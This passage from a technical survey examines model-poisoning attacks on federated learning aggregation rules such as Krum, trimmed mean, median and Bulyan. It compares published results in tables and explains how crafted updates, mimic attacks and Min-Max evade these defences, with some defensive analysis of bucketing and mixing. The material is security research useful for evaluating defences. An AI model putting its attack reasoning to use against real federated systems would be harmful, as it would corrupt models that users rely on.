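The same paper then compromised 20% of the devices and placed the crafted models 1 SD from the honest mean. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with the trimmed mean (the variant that averages the values nearest the median) and 28% with plain averaging. These must be relative drops, since accuracy never exceeded 59.6%. Krum's accuracy would then have ended at about 20%, almost the same as when every device shifted its model by 1 SD, as one would expect if Krum selected a crafted model in nearly every round. Plain averaging lost the least accuracy because it diluted the crafted models to a shift of 0.2 SD, though a single extreme model would have ruined the average.

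### First results for all four rules

In a 2020 USENIX Security paper, Fang and colleagues simulated 100 devices with uneven data (p = 0.5). The attacker controlled 20 of them and sent crafted models in every round. Each device took one gradient step per round, and the trimmed mean dropped the 20 largest and 20 smallest values. Training lasted 500 rounds for logistic regression, a linear classifier, and 2,000 rounds for neural networks. The results are averages over 50 trials.

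The table gives the share of test images misclassified by a neural network trained on MNIST. The rows for random noise and flipped labels are controls.

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random noise | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Flipped labels | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Crafted models, partial knowledge | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Crafted models, full knowledge | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.32 |

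Random guessing among ten digits gives an error rate of 0.90, so the attack made Krum's model nearly useless. The model trained with the trimmed mean still classified more than three quarters of the images correctly.

Fang and colleagues report results for Bulyan only on logistic regression with MNIST, using the malicious models they had crafted for Krum. The attack raised the error rate from 0.14 to 0.36 with partial knowledge and to 0.38 with full knowledge. Bulyan did much better than Krum, whose error rate reached 0.80 on the same task, but the attack did not account for Bulyan's trimming.

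The other datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CH-MNIST (5,000 images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients) and Breast Cancer Wisconsin (569 sets of measurements of cell nuclei). The next table gives the attack impact in percentage points, first with partial and then with full knowledge.

| Data and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 58 / 66 | 11 / 40 | 6 / 16 |
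| MNIST, neural network | 64 / 66 | 8 / 17 | 22 / 26 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 74 / 75 | 16 / 18 | 12 / 20 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 44 / 52 | 52 / 52 | 40 / 46 |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin, neural network | 14 / 14 | 12 / 13 | 14 / 15 |

Neither the trimmed mean nor the median is consistently safer. Fang and colleagues suggest that the damage may depend on the number of input features, which is 4,096 for CH-MNIST, 784 for MNIST and 30 for the breast cancer data. But they also used a different network for CH-MNIST and gave each device only 40 training images, compared with 600 for MNIST, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

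Krum had a higher error rate than plain averaging even without an attack. On CH-MNIST, the rate was 0.29 with Krum and 0.09 with plain averaging. The attack impacts in the table exclude this 20-percentage-point difference because they compare each rule's error rate under attack with the same rule's error rate without an attack.

A server might keep the best model it has seen during training instead of the last one. Fang and colleagues tried this with the MNIST network and let the server choose by test error, which favours the defence. An attacker with full knowledge still raised the error rate to 0.70 for Krum, 0.18 for the trimmed mean and 0.32 for the median. Keeping the best model helped most when the server used the median and the attacker had partial knowledge, where it cut the error rate from 0.28 to 0.11. Training error kept falling until the model converged, so watching for a sudden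 rise would not have exposed the attack.

### Controls

In the random-noise control, the compromised devices draw each parameter from a normal distribution fitted to that parameter's values in the local models before the attack. The resulting models are about as far from the honest mean as honest models are, but they don't deviate from it in a common direction. Random noise did almost no harm on MNIST, so the damage in the last two rows comes from the direction of the crafted models. But on CH-MNIST, it raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 0.17 to 0.25.

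Label flipping, a crude data poisoning attack that Yin and colleagues had used, was also weak in most cases. Exceptions include the median on MNIST and, on CH-MNIST, Krum (whose error rate rose from 0.29 to 0.43) and the trimmed mean (from 0.17 to 0.37).

Fang and colleagues also tested back-gradient optimisation, a far more elaborate kind of data poisoning that searches for the most harmful training examples. Ten days of computation on a graphics card produced 240 such examples for a set of 6,000 MNIST images. They raised the error rate of ordinary, centralised logistic regression from 0.10 to 0.16. When the attacker spread them over 20 compromised devices, the error rate rose by only 2 percentage points with Krum and 1 point with the trimmed mean or the median. Local model poisoning with partial knowledge raised it by 62 points with Krum, 15 with the trimmed mean and 6 with the median.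 The comparison is uneven, since the poisoned examples made up 4% of the data while the attacker controlled 20% of the devices, but an attacker who can send any model still has little reason to use back-gradient optimisation.

Another comparison tests whether the attacker needs the signs in the directed deviation. With logistic regression on MNIST and a full-knowledge attacker, maximising only the distance from the honest result left the trimmed mean with an error rate of 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 it had without an attack. The directed goal gave 0.52. For the median, the error rate was 0.12 with the undirected goal and 0.29 with the directed one. Without the signs, the attacker pushes each parameter to whichever side allows the larger deviation, which is sometimes the direction training was already moving it. Krum was the exception, with error rates of 0.87 for the undirected goal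 and 0.80 for the directed one.

### Stronger attacks, and IID data

The attacks also work when the data are IID. In the comparison with back-gradient optimisation, Fang and colleagues distributed the 6,000 images at random, and their full-knowledge attack still raised the error rate from 0.23 to 0.89 for Krum, from 0.12 to 0.32 for the trimmed mean and from 0.13 to 0.21 for the median. But each device held only 60 images, so the honest models probably differed considerably through sampling noise alone.

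In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used IID data as their main setting because they considered it the hardest for an attacker. They divided CIFAR-10 among 50 devices, MNIST among 100, and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, among 80. The attacker controlled 20% of the devices. They measured attack impact on the best model seen in training and averaged the results over three runs.

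The table shows Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's results for CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, when the attacker has full knowledge. The earlier attack comes from Fang and colleagues, and the tailored attack is the one Shejwalkar and Houmansadr adapted to each aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Impact of earlier attack (points) | Impact of tailored attack (points) | Accuracy under tailored attack (%) |
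|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 43.6 | 9.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 45.6 | 21.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 21.9 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 24.6 |

IID data remove only one source of variation among the honest devices' gradients. Each device still computed its gradient on its own random batch of 250 images, and the noise from this sampling was enough to hide a very damaging update.

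On MNIST, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 33.9 points with Krum, 7.5 with Bulyan, 11.0 with the trimmed mean and 4.4 with the median. On Purchase, it lowered accuracy by 61.3 points with Krum, 28.7 with Bulyan, 23.4 with the trimmed mean and 11.0 with the median.

The earlier attack did far less damage in this study than in the one by Fang and colleagues, who introduced it. On MNIST with full knowledge, it lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with the trimmed mean and 1.7 with the median, whereas Fang and colleagues had measured drops of 17 and 26 points with a neural network. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say that the attack works on synthetic non-IID data but performs poorly on IID data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 20 points on 6,000 randomly distributed images. The two studies also differ in batch size (100 images instead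 of 32), in the optimiser, and in whether they score the best model or the last. The attack on Krum may differ too, since Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it as starting from the honest mean instead of the received global model.

Mouri and colleagues reran the older attacks in 2026, again mostly on IID data with 20% of devices compromised, and got a different ranking. Fang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by 21.3 points on MNIST and 52.4 on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, and by 14.3 and 34.6 points with the median. In all four cases it did more damage than Min-Max, Min-Sum or the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. All these studies come from people presenting a new attack, who have little reason to get the most out of rival attacks. The studies all show that the attacks do serious damage, but we can't tell from their figures which attack is worst.

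### Krum's reliance on one model

In the AlexNet table, the tailored attack lowers accuracy by a similar amount under Krum and the trimmed mean, but Krum's model starts 14 points lower. It ends at 9.9%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, so it could hardly have lost more.

Krum's accuracy also fell to the level of guessing on Purchase (0.8%) and on CIFAR-10 with VGG11, a larger network (10.5%). Multi-Krum, which scores models by the same distances but averages several of them, kept 70.5% accuracy on Purchase and 42.9% with VGG11 under an attack designed for it. When Krum selects a crafted model, that model becomes the entire global model, while under Multi-Krum honest models usually dilute it. Fang and colleagues explain Krum's poor results in their experiments the same way.

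On Purchase, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* raised Krum's accuracy from 62.1% to 77.9%, which fits this explanation. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the small perturbation acted as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. Another possible reason is that the crafted update is the mean of many honest updates plus a small shift, so when Krum selects it, the server gets something close to the average that Krum normally discards.

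### What the attacker needs to know

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr separately varied whether the attacker knew the honest devices' updates and whether it knew the aggregation rule. The table shows the attacks' impact for CIFAR-10 with AlexNet. Where the attacker knows the rule, the impact is that of the attack tailored to it; otherwise, it is that of Min-Max or Min-Sum, whichever did more damage.

| Rule | Knows both | Knows only the rule | Knows only the updates | Knows neither |
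|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Bulyan | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Median | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |

Keeping both the aggregation rule and the honest updates secret would have barely protected the median. For Krum, keeping the rule secret reduced the damage by about 13 points, because an attacker who can run Krum in advance can push the crafted update to the limit of what Krum accepts. Keeping the honest updates secret made almost no difference here, though with VGG11 it cut the tailored attack's impact on Krum from 49.1 to 32.2 points. Differences of a few points mean little with only three runs. In one case, Min-Max did 3.9 points more damage with less knowledge, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to chance.

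With IID data, the compromised devices' updates are a good sample of all devices' updates. Partial knowledge sometimes weakened the attacks more on the uneven data that Fang and colleagues used. It reduced the impact on the trimmed mean from 40 to 11 points for logistic regression on MNIST, but made no difference for the trimmed mean on CH-MNIST.

An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can also craft models for one rule and hope that they work against another. Fang and colleagues tested this using logistic regression on MNIST and an attacker with partial knowledge.

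| Models crafted for | Error rate, Krum | Error rate, trimmed mean | Error rate, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Models crafted for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. This agrees with the idealised calculation, in which values just beyond the honest extremes put a model too far from the others for Krum to select it. Models crafted for Krum did affect the trimmed mean and the median. Fang and colleagues say these models transfer well, citing a 25% relative increase in the trimmed mean's error rate, which is 3 percentage points. Judging by the CIFAR-10 results, an attacker who doesn't know the rule would do better with Min-Max or Min-Sum.

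### How many devices the attacker needs

Krum can fail when only a few devices are compromised. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied the compromised share from 5% to 24%, with the attacker having partial knowledge. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, their tailored attack reduced Krum's accuracy to the level of random guessing at 5%, which is two or three of the 50 devices. On Purchase, the tailored attack did the same at 5%, and Min-Sum, which doesn't use knowledge of the aggregation rule, did so at 10%. In the simulations for *A Little Is Enough*, compromising 5% of devices reduced Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a third.

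With the other rules, damage grew more steadily as the share of compromised devices rose. The earlier calculations predict this difference. Raising the number of compromised devices from 5 to 20 out of 100 nearly quadruples the shift in the trimmed mean, but it increases the distance at which Krum still accepts a crafted model by less than a third. Once the attacker can get Krum to select a crafted model, extra devices therefore add little to the attack.

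Fang and colleagues found that their attacks on MNIST became effective only when more than 10% to 15% of devices were compromised. Their attack on Krum has to push the model backwards, which is harder than slowing its progress. Krum's error rate was also erratic, falling when the compromised share rose from 5% to 10% with logistic regression and from 10% to 15% with the neural network. Fang and colleagues suspect that this too happens because Krum returns a single model.

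When the attacker sent crafted models in a random fraction of the rounds, the median's error rate rose with that fraction. Adding devices while keeping the compromised share the same did not make the federation safer. Under partial knowledge, the attack grew stronger as the number of devices increased, because the attacker guessed more directions correctly.

### Easy datasets and a known c

Tests on MNIST can make an aggregation rule look much safer than it is. The tailored attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr lowered accuracy under the median by 4.4 points on MNIST and 40.9 on CIFAR-10, both with IID data and 20% of devices compromised. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) calls MNIST intrinsically robust, since a model trained on it may withstand an attack simply because the task is easy. Of the 50 defence papers it surveyed, about 30% used only MNIST and about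 half used IID data.

The attack papers tested a wider range of data, including shopping records and medical measurements, but all of these experiments train fairly small classifiers. None trains a language model, although predicting the next word on a phone is one of the best-known uses of federated learning. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) warns that conclusions from one easy type of data may not hold for systems that combine images, text and tables.

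These simulations may overstate the damage because of how the devices were trained. In the main experiments by Fang and colleagues and by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, devices took one gradient step per round, whereas real devices often take many before sending an update. Khan and colleagues found the trimmed mean more vulnerable with single steps, because slower training gives the attacker more rounds. When Fang and colleagues let each device take ten steps, their attack on the median still raised the error rate by more than 30% in relative terms. However, the honest models were more alike than with one step, and the error rate was lower.

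Giving the server the exact value of c, by contrast, makes the simulated damage too small, because a real server might underestimate c and leave extreme values untrimmed. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that underestimating c can make the error arbitrarily large.

A high estimate has a price too, as Yang and colleagues showed for a server that nobody attacks. Chen and colleagues extend this result to servers under attack. If a rule is built to tolerate ĉ compromised devices and the true number c is no larger, its robustness coefficient κ cannot be below

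ĉ/(m − c − ĉ).

With m = 100 and c = 20, this floor is 0.33 when the server estimates c exactly and 1 when it assumes 40. The floor is for the worst possible set of honest updates, so a cautious estimate may do less harm in practice. In the simulations by Fang and colleagues, trimming more values than necessary slightly raised the error rate when nobody attacked. They did not simulate a server that trims too few values, which would leave the trimmed mean without any protection.

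## Simulations that vary how much honest data differ

If uneven data make the attacks worse, damage should rise when the devices' data are made less alike and nothing else changes. But the attack may not cause all of the drop in accuracy, because the aggregation rules can lose accuracy on uneven data even when every device is honest.

### Accuracy lost without an attacker

Karimireddy and colleagues measured this loss on a version of MNIST in which each digit has about half as many images as the one before, so the most common digit has 500 times as many as the rarest. For the non-IID runs, they sorted the images by label and split them equally among 20 devices (24 according to the appendix). About half of the devices then held only the most common digit, and the six rarest digits together fit on one or two devices.

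Plain averaging reached about 98.8% accuracy on both IID and non-IID data. Krum's accuracy fell from 97.95% on IID data to 89.90% on non-IID data, and the median's fell from 97.72% to 80.36%. When a parameter matters only for a rare digit, one or two devices change it strongly, and the median discards their values as extremes. Krum tends to return a model from the large group of similar devices. With averaging, every update contributes to the result.

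The test set is as imbalanced as the training set, which hides much of the damage. The two most common digits make up 75% of the images and the top three make up 87%, so a model that has learned only two or three digits can reach the median's 80% accuracy. On a test set with equal numbers of every digit, that model would score at most 30%. The IID and non-IID runs may also differ in more than how the images were split, because the appendix lists both a balanced and an imbalanced dataset for this experiment.

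*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes an effect in the same direction, with a substantial penalty on non-IID data for rules that treat each parameter separately. It proposes a replacement meant to avoid any penalty when nobody attacks.

### The mimic attack

In the mimic attack, also by Karimireddy and colleagues, all compromised devices copy the update of one honest device, so the server cannot filter out the copies by their content. To choose a target, the attacker watches the honest updates for about one pass through the data, finds the direction in which they vary most, and copies the device whose update lies furthest along it. The attack requires full knowledge, and the attacker would have to vary the copies slightly if the server looked for exact duplicates.

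In the nine-device example, suppose the three compromised devices copy the lowest honest update. In the spread set they send −0.6. Krum then returns −0.6, the median is 0.0 and the trimmed mean is 0.07, while the honest mean is 1.0. In the tight set they send 0.8. Krum then returns 0.8, and the median and trimmed mean are both 0.9. With a single parameter, copying the most extreme honest device harms the trimmed mean and the median as much as sending slightly more extreme values. In a large model this attack is weaker because no honest device is the most extreme in every parameter.

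The table shows percent test accuracy on balanced MNIST after 600 rounds, with 5 of 25 devices compromised. In the non-IID runs, each honest device held images of only one or two digits.

| Rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Median | 90.80 | 64.27 |

Under plain averaging, the copies raise one device's weight from 5% to 24%, which does almost no harm. They do much more harm under Krum, which here scores each update by its distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. Five of the copied device's neighbours are at distance zero, so if the honest updates are otherwise equally far apart, its score is 28% lower than any other device's. The server therefore keeps selecting a model trained on one or two digits.

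Karimireddy and colleagues give no attack-free result for this dataset and training length, so uneven data alone may account for some of the 53-point accuracy gap between Krum's two results.

Krum can also favour compromised devices that do not copy other devices' updates. In another run on non-IID MNIST, two of 20 devices trained on flipped labels, and Krum selected one of them in almost every round. The compromised devices could use the whole dataset, while each honest device had only its own part, so the compromised devices' updates were probably more like each other, and closer to the middle, than those of the honest devices.

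### Crafted models at different values of p and α

Fang and colleagues varied p, the degree to which devices' data were non-IID, on MNIST with logistic regression and a neural network. For the trimmed mean and the median, error rates under their attacks rose with p. Error rates also rose under random noise, under label flipping and with no attack, so the rise alone does not show that the attacks became stronger.

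Under the attack on Krum, the error rate fluctuated as p increased. At the default p of 0.5 it was already between 0.72 and 0.80, and guessing among ten digits gives 0.90, so it had little room to rise. This makes it impossible to tell from these results whether uneven data helps the attack.

The breakdown-point argument is a reason to expect the median to perform worse at high p. With 100 devices, ten classes and p = 1, only ten devices hold any given digit, fewer than the 20 compromised ones.

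Shejwalkar and Houmansadr provide a better test by reporting attack impact, which excludes the accuracy lost without an attacker. They varied p from 0.1 to 0.9 on MNIST and Purchase, with 20% of devices compromised and an attacker who did not see the honest updates. Impact rose with p for all five attacks they compared. However, they tested only Multi-Krum and the median, so this result is not direct evidence about Krum, Bulyan or the trimmed mean. Purchase has 100 classes, so its data would be IID at p = 0.01 and are uneven even at the lowest setting tested.

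Studies that use the Dirichlet scheme mostly agree with Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. In *KeTS* (2025), accuracy under Krum, the trimmed mean and the median rose as the devices' class mixtures became more alike, though accuracy alone again does not separate the two effects. *Giskard* (2026) tested a median against inner product manipulation and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, both tuned with full knowledge. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this median performed about as well as the trimmed mean until the data became severely uneven, in settings the paper describes as stress tests and not as typical of real systems. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, found that almost all model poisoning attacks were more effective on non-IID data.

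For Krum, some of the clearest figures come from backdoor attacks, which are targeted. *DOPA* (2025) reports that one backdoor attack succeeded on 11% of its chosen inputs at α = 0.9 and on 71% at α = 0.1. The backdoor by Subramanian and colleagues succeeded on at least 98% of inputs at α = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. These rates are too close to 100% to show any trend.

### Handwriting from real people

Changing p or α changes which labels a device holds, but real devices also differ in other ways. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, lists differences in setting, device quality, sensor type and how often a device takes part. It advises against judging an attack on a single way of dividing the data.

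The synthetic schemes also have side effects. The group scheme gives every device in a group the same expected mixture, so with 100 devices and ten classes, each device has nine others with similar data, which may not be true of real users. Some versions of the Dirichlet scheme divide each class among the devices instead of drawing a mixture for each device, so the amount of data per device also varies. With 20 devices and ten equally common classes, the standard deviation of dataset size is about 30% of the average at α = 1 and 80% at α = 0.1. Lowering α in these versions therefore makes both the class mixtures and the dataset sizes differ more between devices.

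FEMNIST avoids these artificial choices, since each device holds the letters and digits one person wrote. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used 3,400 devices with an average of 227 characters each, and the server selected 60 of them per round. Every device computed its gradient on all its data, so there was no sampling noise from random batches, and honest gradients differed only because the devices held different data.

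The table gives attack impact in percentage points, first for an attacker who knows the honest updates and then for one who doesn't.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack by Fang and colleagues | Tailored attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 69.3 | 18.3 / 1.9 | 30.0 / 2.9 | 0.1 / 1.1 | 9.8 / 8.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 86.6 | 34.5 / 30.8 | 78.8 / 57.1 | 79.5 / 79.5 | 61.7 / 61.4 |
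| Bulyan | 86.1 | 38.9 / 35.6 | 41.0 / 40.5 | 20.1 / 18.7 | 40.0 / 30.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.7 | 7.2 / 7.9 | 24.3 / 20.1 | 29.7 / 24.7 | 26.8 / 25.2 |
| Median | 77.1 | 2.7 / 0.8 | 30.2 / 18.2 | 26.7 / 19.8 | 17.1 / 16.6 |

Not every attack was strong on naturally uneven data. The attack by Fang and colleagues lowered accuracy under the median by at most 2.7 points here. The tailored attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 24.3 points, about half as much as on IID CIFAR-10. The datasets and networks also differ, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of uneven data.

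Oddly, Min-Max lowered Krum's accuracy by only 0.1 points but Multi-Krum's by 79.5. A few unusual devices can loosen the Min-Max limit so much that Krum discards the crafted updates. Suppose, in the idealised case of 100 devices with 20 compromised, that most honest updates are at distance S from their mean but two are at 3S. The Min-Max limit is then the distance between those two updates, which allows a crafted update as far as 3S from the mean. Krum still accepts crafted updates only up to about 1.3S, because it scores each update by its distances to its nearest neighbours, so the two unusual devices hardly affect the other scores.

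Multi-Krum averages several updates, so it also includes some with worse scores. On data as varied as FEMNIST, the crafted updates probably score better than the most unusual honest ones and so enter the average. Uneven data cannot fully explain why Krum was little affected, though, since Min-Max also lowered Krum's accuracy by just 0.1 points on IID MNIST.

### Uneven data also mislead the attacker

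On FEMNIST, the tailored attack's impact on Krum fell from 30.0 to 2.9 points when the attacker did not know the honest updates. On IID CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the same loss of knowledge reduced the impact by only half a point. A few people's handwriting does not represent everyone else's well, so the attacker misjudges both where the honest updates are and what Krum will accept.

A rough calculation for the trimmed mean shows how this can cancel the attacker's gain. In the earlier example with 20 of 100 devices compromised, an attacker with partial knowledge guessed 76% of the directions correctly. The mean honest change was about 0.16 standard deviations (SD), and extreme values shifted the trimmed mean by 0.42 SD. Wrong guesses cancel correct ones, so the average directed deviation is (0.76 − 0.24) × 0.42 ≈ 0.22 SD.

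If differences in data double the SD while the mean change stays the same, the shift in each parameter also doubles, but only 64% of the attacker's guesses are correct. The average directed deviation is then 0.23 of the original SD, hardly more than before. With full knowledge, it would have doubled from 0.42 to 0.84. For an attacker who has to guess, this average stays below 1.5 times the mean honest change, however much the honest devices' changes differ.

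That is still enough to reverse training on average. A large shift in a wrongly guessed direction may also damage the model, which could be why Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that impact rose with p even for attackers with partial knowledge.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where more uneven data protected the model. Under local differential privacy, each device adds random noise to what it sends, so that the server cannot infer much about any single training example. In the paper's attack, the compromised devices train to increase the loss on their own data. They then adjust the result so that the aggregation rule should not filter it out. For the trimmed mean, they clip each parameter to the range of honest values that trimming would leave.

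The researchers varied α from 1 to 1,000,000 on MNIST with 20 devices. Under the trimmed mean, the attacked model was more accurate at α = 1 than at α = 100 in both privacy protocols they tested with this rule. They suggest that compromised devices with very unbalanced data produce lopsided updates, which the server is more likely to exclude. The attacker sees the honest updates but uses the compromised devices' data to set the direction of the attack, which becomes less useful as the devices' data diverge.

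Under Multi-Krum, two compromised devices could prevent the model from converging at α = 1, 10 and 100, while near-IID data gave much better protection. But α = 100 is already close to IID, since two random examples from one device share a label about 10.1% of the time, compared with 10% for perfectly even data. Wang and colleagues also chose a number of compromised devices near the point where the attack starts to succeed, so a very small change can decide the outcome. The contrast between α = 100 and larger values is therefore weak evidence about uneven data in general.

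### Attacks that exploit skewed updates

STRIKE, the attack that hides crafted updates in the densest group of honest ones, depends more directly on uneven data. Liu and colleagues compared it with six other attacks, including Min-Max, Min-Sum, inner product manipulation and the mimic attack. The table shows accuracy, in percent, under STRIKE and under the most damaging of the other six. ImageNet-12 is a subset of a large collection of photographs.

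| Dataset | Multi-Krum, STRIKE | Multi-Krum, best other attack | Median, STRIKE | Median, best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| ImageNet-12 | 27.2 | 52.7 | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| FEMNIST | 22.1 | 62.1 | 55.2 | 58.4 |

Against Multi-Krum, STRIKE leads the other attacks by 5 points on CIFAR-10 and by 40 on FEMNIST. Liu and colleagues suspect that honest updates are more skewed on FEMNIST and ImageNet-12. STRIKE's lead is smaller against the median, which does not search for dense groups of whole models, and on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST that lead is within the variation between runs. When Liu and colleagues made the data more alike, STRIKE's lead shrank, as expected if the attack depends on skew.

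The mimic attack did little harm here. On FEMNIST it left Multi-Krum at 83.2% accuracy and the median at 74.0%, among the highest accuracies under the seven attacks. Copying one device does the most harm when that device holds data from only one or two classes, as in the experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, but a person's handwriting samples usually cover many characters.

The disagreement over Min-Max is more puzzling. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum's accuracy under this attack was 68.4% in the study by Liu and colleagues but only 7.1% in the one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, although a fifth of the devices were compromised in both. One difference is that devices made several passes through their data each round in Liu and colleagues' study but took a single gradient step in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's.

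### Local training steps

Fang and colleagues saw lower error rates with more local steps, which they attribute partly to less diverse local models. Whether more steps should make local models less diverse depends on why the honest updates differ.

With the loss ½(w − t)² again, where t is the value that best fits a device's data, and a step size of 0.1, one step moves w a tenth of the way to t and ten steps move it 65% of the way. The honest mean update and the differences caused by different values of t (ζ) both become 6.5 times as large, so their ratio stays the same. Sampling noise (σ) becomes only 2.2 times as large, because the errors of the ten batches partly cancel, so it falls to a third of its previous size relative to the honest mean update.

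More local steps should therefore make an attack harder when honest updates differ mostly because of random batches, and help much less when they differ mostly because of the devices' data. Experiments in *ProDiGy* (2025) fit this prediction. With ten devices, three of them compromised, several local steps made the tested rules more robust on IID CIFAR-10. On strongly non-IID data, neither local steps nor momentum on the devices helped consistently, and many of the rules did no better than guessing under the worst attack tested.

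Momentum on the devices has the same limit, since it also averages over batches. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) found that methods that use it suffered most from non-IID data, and two of them degraded severely under an attack designed to exploit such data. Moving the momentum from the devices to the server generally gave higher accuracy. When compromised devices reversed the signs of their updates, this change raised one method's accuracy by 5.9 points in one setting and 6.7 in another.

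## Simulations of repaired and replacement rules

Some defences for non-IID data keep Krum, the trimmed mean or the median but change the inputs to the rule. Others check updates in a new way or limit how much any one device can contribute. A defence may succeed in a simulation only because the attacks were designed for other targets, so it matters whether anyone has designed an attack against that defence.

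### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing along with the mimic attack. In bucketing, the server shuffles the updates, splits them into groups of s, averages each group and applies the aggregation rule to the averages. Averaging divides the variance by s, so the averages of all-honest groups differ less than single honest updates do.

In the earlier example without an attacker, five devices hold −1 and four hold +1, so the median is −1, far from the mean of −0.11. Averaging the values in random groups of three and taking the median of the three averages gives a result closer to the mean. The result is always −0.33 or +0.33, and over many groupings it averages −0.19.

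The table shows test accuracy in percent on non-IID MNIST, with and without groups of two.

| Setting | Krum | Krum with bucketing | Median | Median with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common digits, no attacker | 89.90 | 93.27 | 80.36 | 95.59 |
| Mimic attack, 5 of 25 devices compromised | 37.33 | 53.15 | 64.27 | 78.60 |

Under the mimic attack, both rules still do much worse than plain averaging, which reached 92.67%.

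With bucketing, one compromised device contaminates its whole group, so the compromised share of the inputs can rise by a factor of up to s. If 20 of 100 devices are compromised, random pairing contaminates about 18 of the 50 pairs, and grouping in threes contaminates almost half of the groups. Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantees require this share to stay below a quarter for Krum and below a half for the median. At 20% compromised devices, the guarantees therefore cover the median with pairs but Krum only without grouping.

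Attackers who send extreme values can exploit this. If honest values follow a bell curve, such an attack shifts the ordinary median by 0.32 standard deviations (SD) of a single honest device's values when 20 of 100 devices are compromised. Averaging the updates in pairs raises the shift to 0.55 SD, because 18 of the 50 averages are extreme and the median falls between the 7th and 8th lowest of the other 32. The trimmed mean's shift rises from 0.42 to 0.58 SD if the server still drops 20 values at each end. Bucketing helps when a rule ignores a minority of honest devices, but it can increase the shift when the attacker pushes every parameter to one side.

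Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found a large effect of this kind on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset. They tested resampling, an earlier version of bucketing. Karimireddy and colleagues report that the two perform identically. The table gives attack impact in percentage points, without and then with resampling, for an attacker who knows the honest devices' updates.

| Rule | Tailored attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
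|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 30.0 / 47.8 | 0.1 / 64.0 | 9.8 / 43.6 |
| Bulyan | 41.0 / 76.8 | 20.1 / 81.7 | 40.0 / 53.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 24.3 / 70.3 | 29.7 / 81.2 | 26.8 / 46.0 |

When the attacker did not know the honest updates, resampling still increased the attack's impact in seven of nine cases, all except Min-Max and Min-Sum against Bulyan. These two attacks defeated resampling in most cases, although they were not designed to.

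Karimireddy and colleagues reported better results for pairing on non-IID MNIST, where it improved almost every rule under five attacks, including inner product manipulation and the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. They did not test Min-Max, Min-Sum or attacks tailored to each rule.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* uses groups of similar updates instead of random groups. The server replaces each update with the average of the m − c updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the usual rule. The grouping is deterministic, and a crafted update far from the honest ones enters few of the averages. Finding the neighbours takes about as much computation as Krum.

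In the spread set of the nine-device example, three crafted updates at −0.5 made Krum return −0.5. Mixing averages each update with its five nearest neighbours, and turns five of the nine updates into −0.22, one into 0.50 and three into 1.02. Krum then returns −0.22, so the model still moves backwards, but by less than half as much. The median gets worse, falling from 0.0 to −0.22, because averaging with the crafted updates lowers two honest updates to −0.22.

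The paper proves that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient κ to at most

8c/(m − c) · (κ + 1).

For the modified Krum with one of 100 devices compromised, mixing lowers the bound from 6.1 to 0.57. When ten devices are compromised, the bound is about 6.9 with mixing and 6.8 without it, and when 20 are compromised, it is 18 with mixing and 8 without. Mixing therefore improves the guarantee for Krum only when fewer than about a tenth of the devices are compromised.

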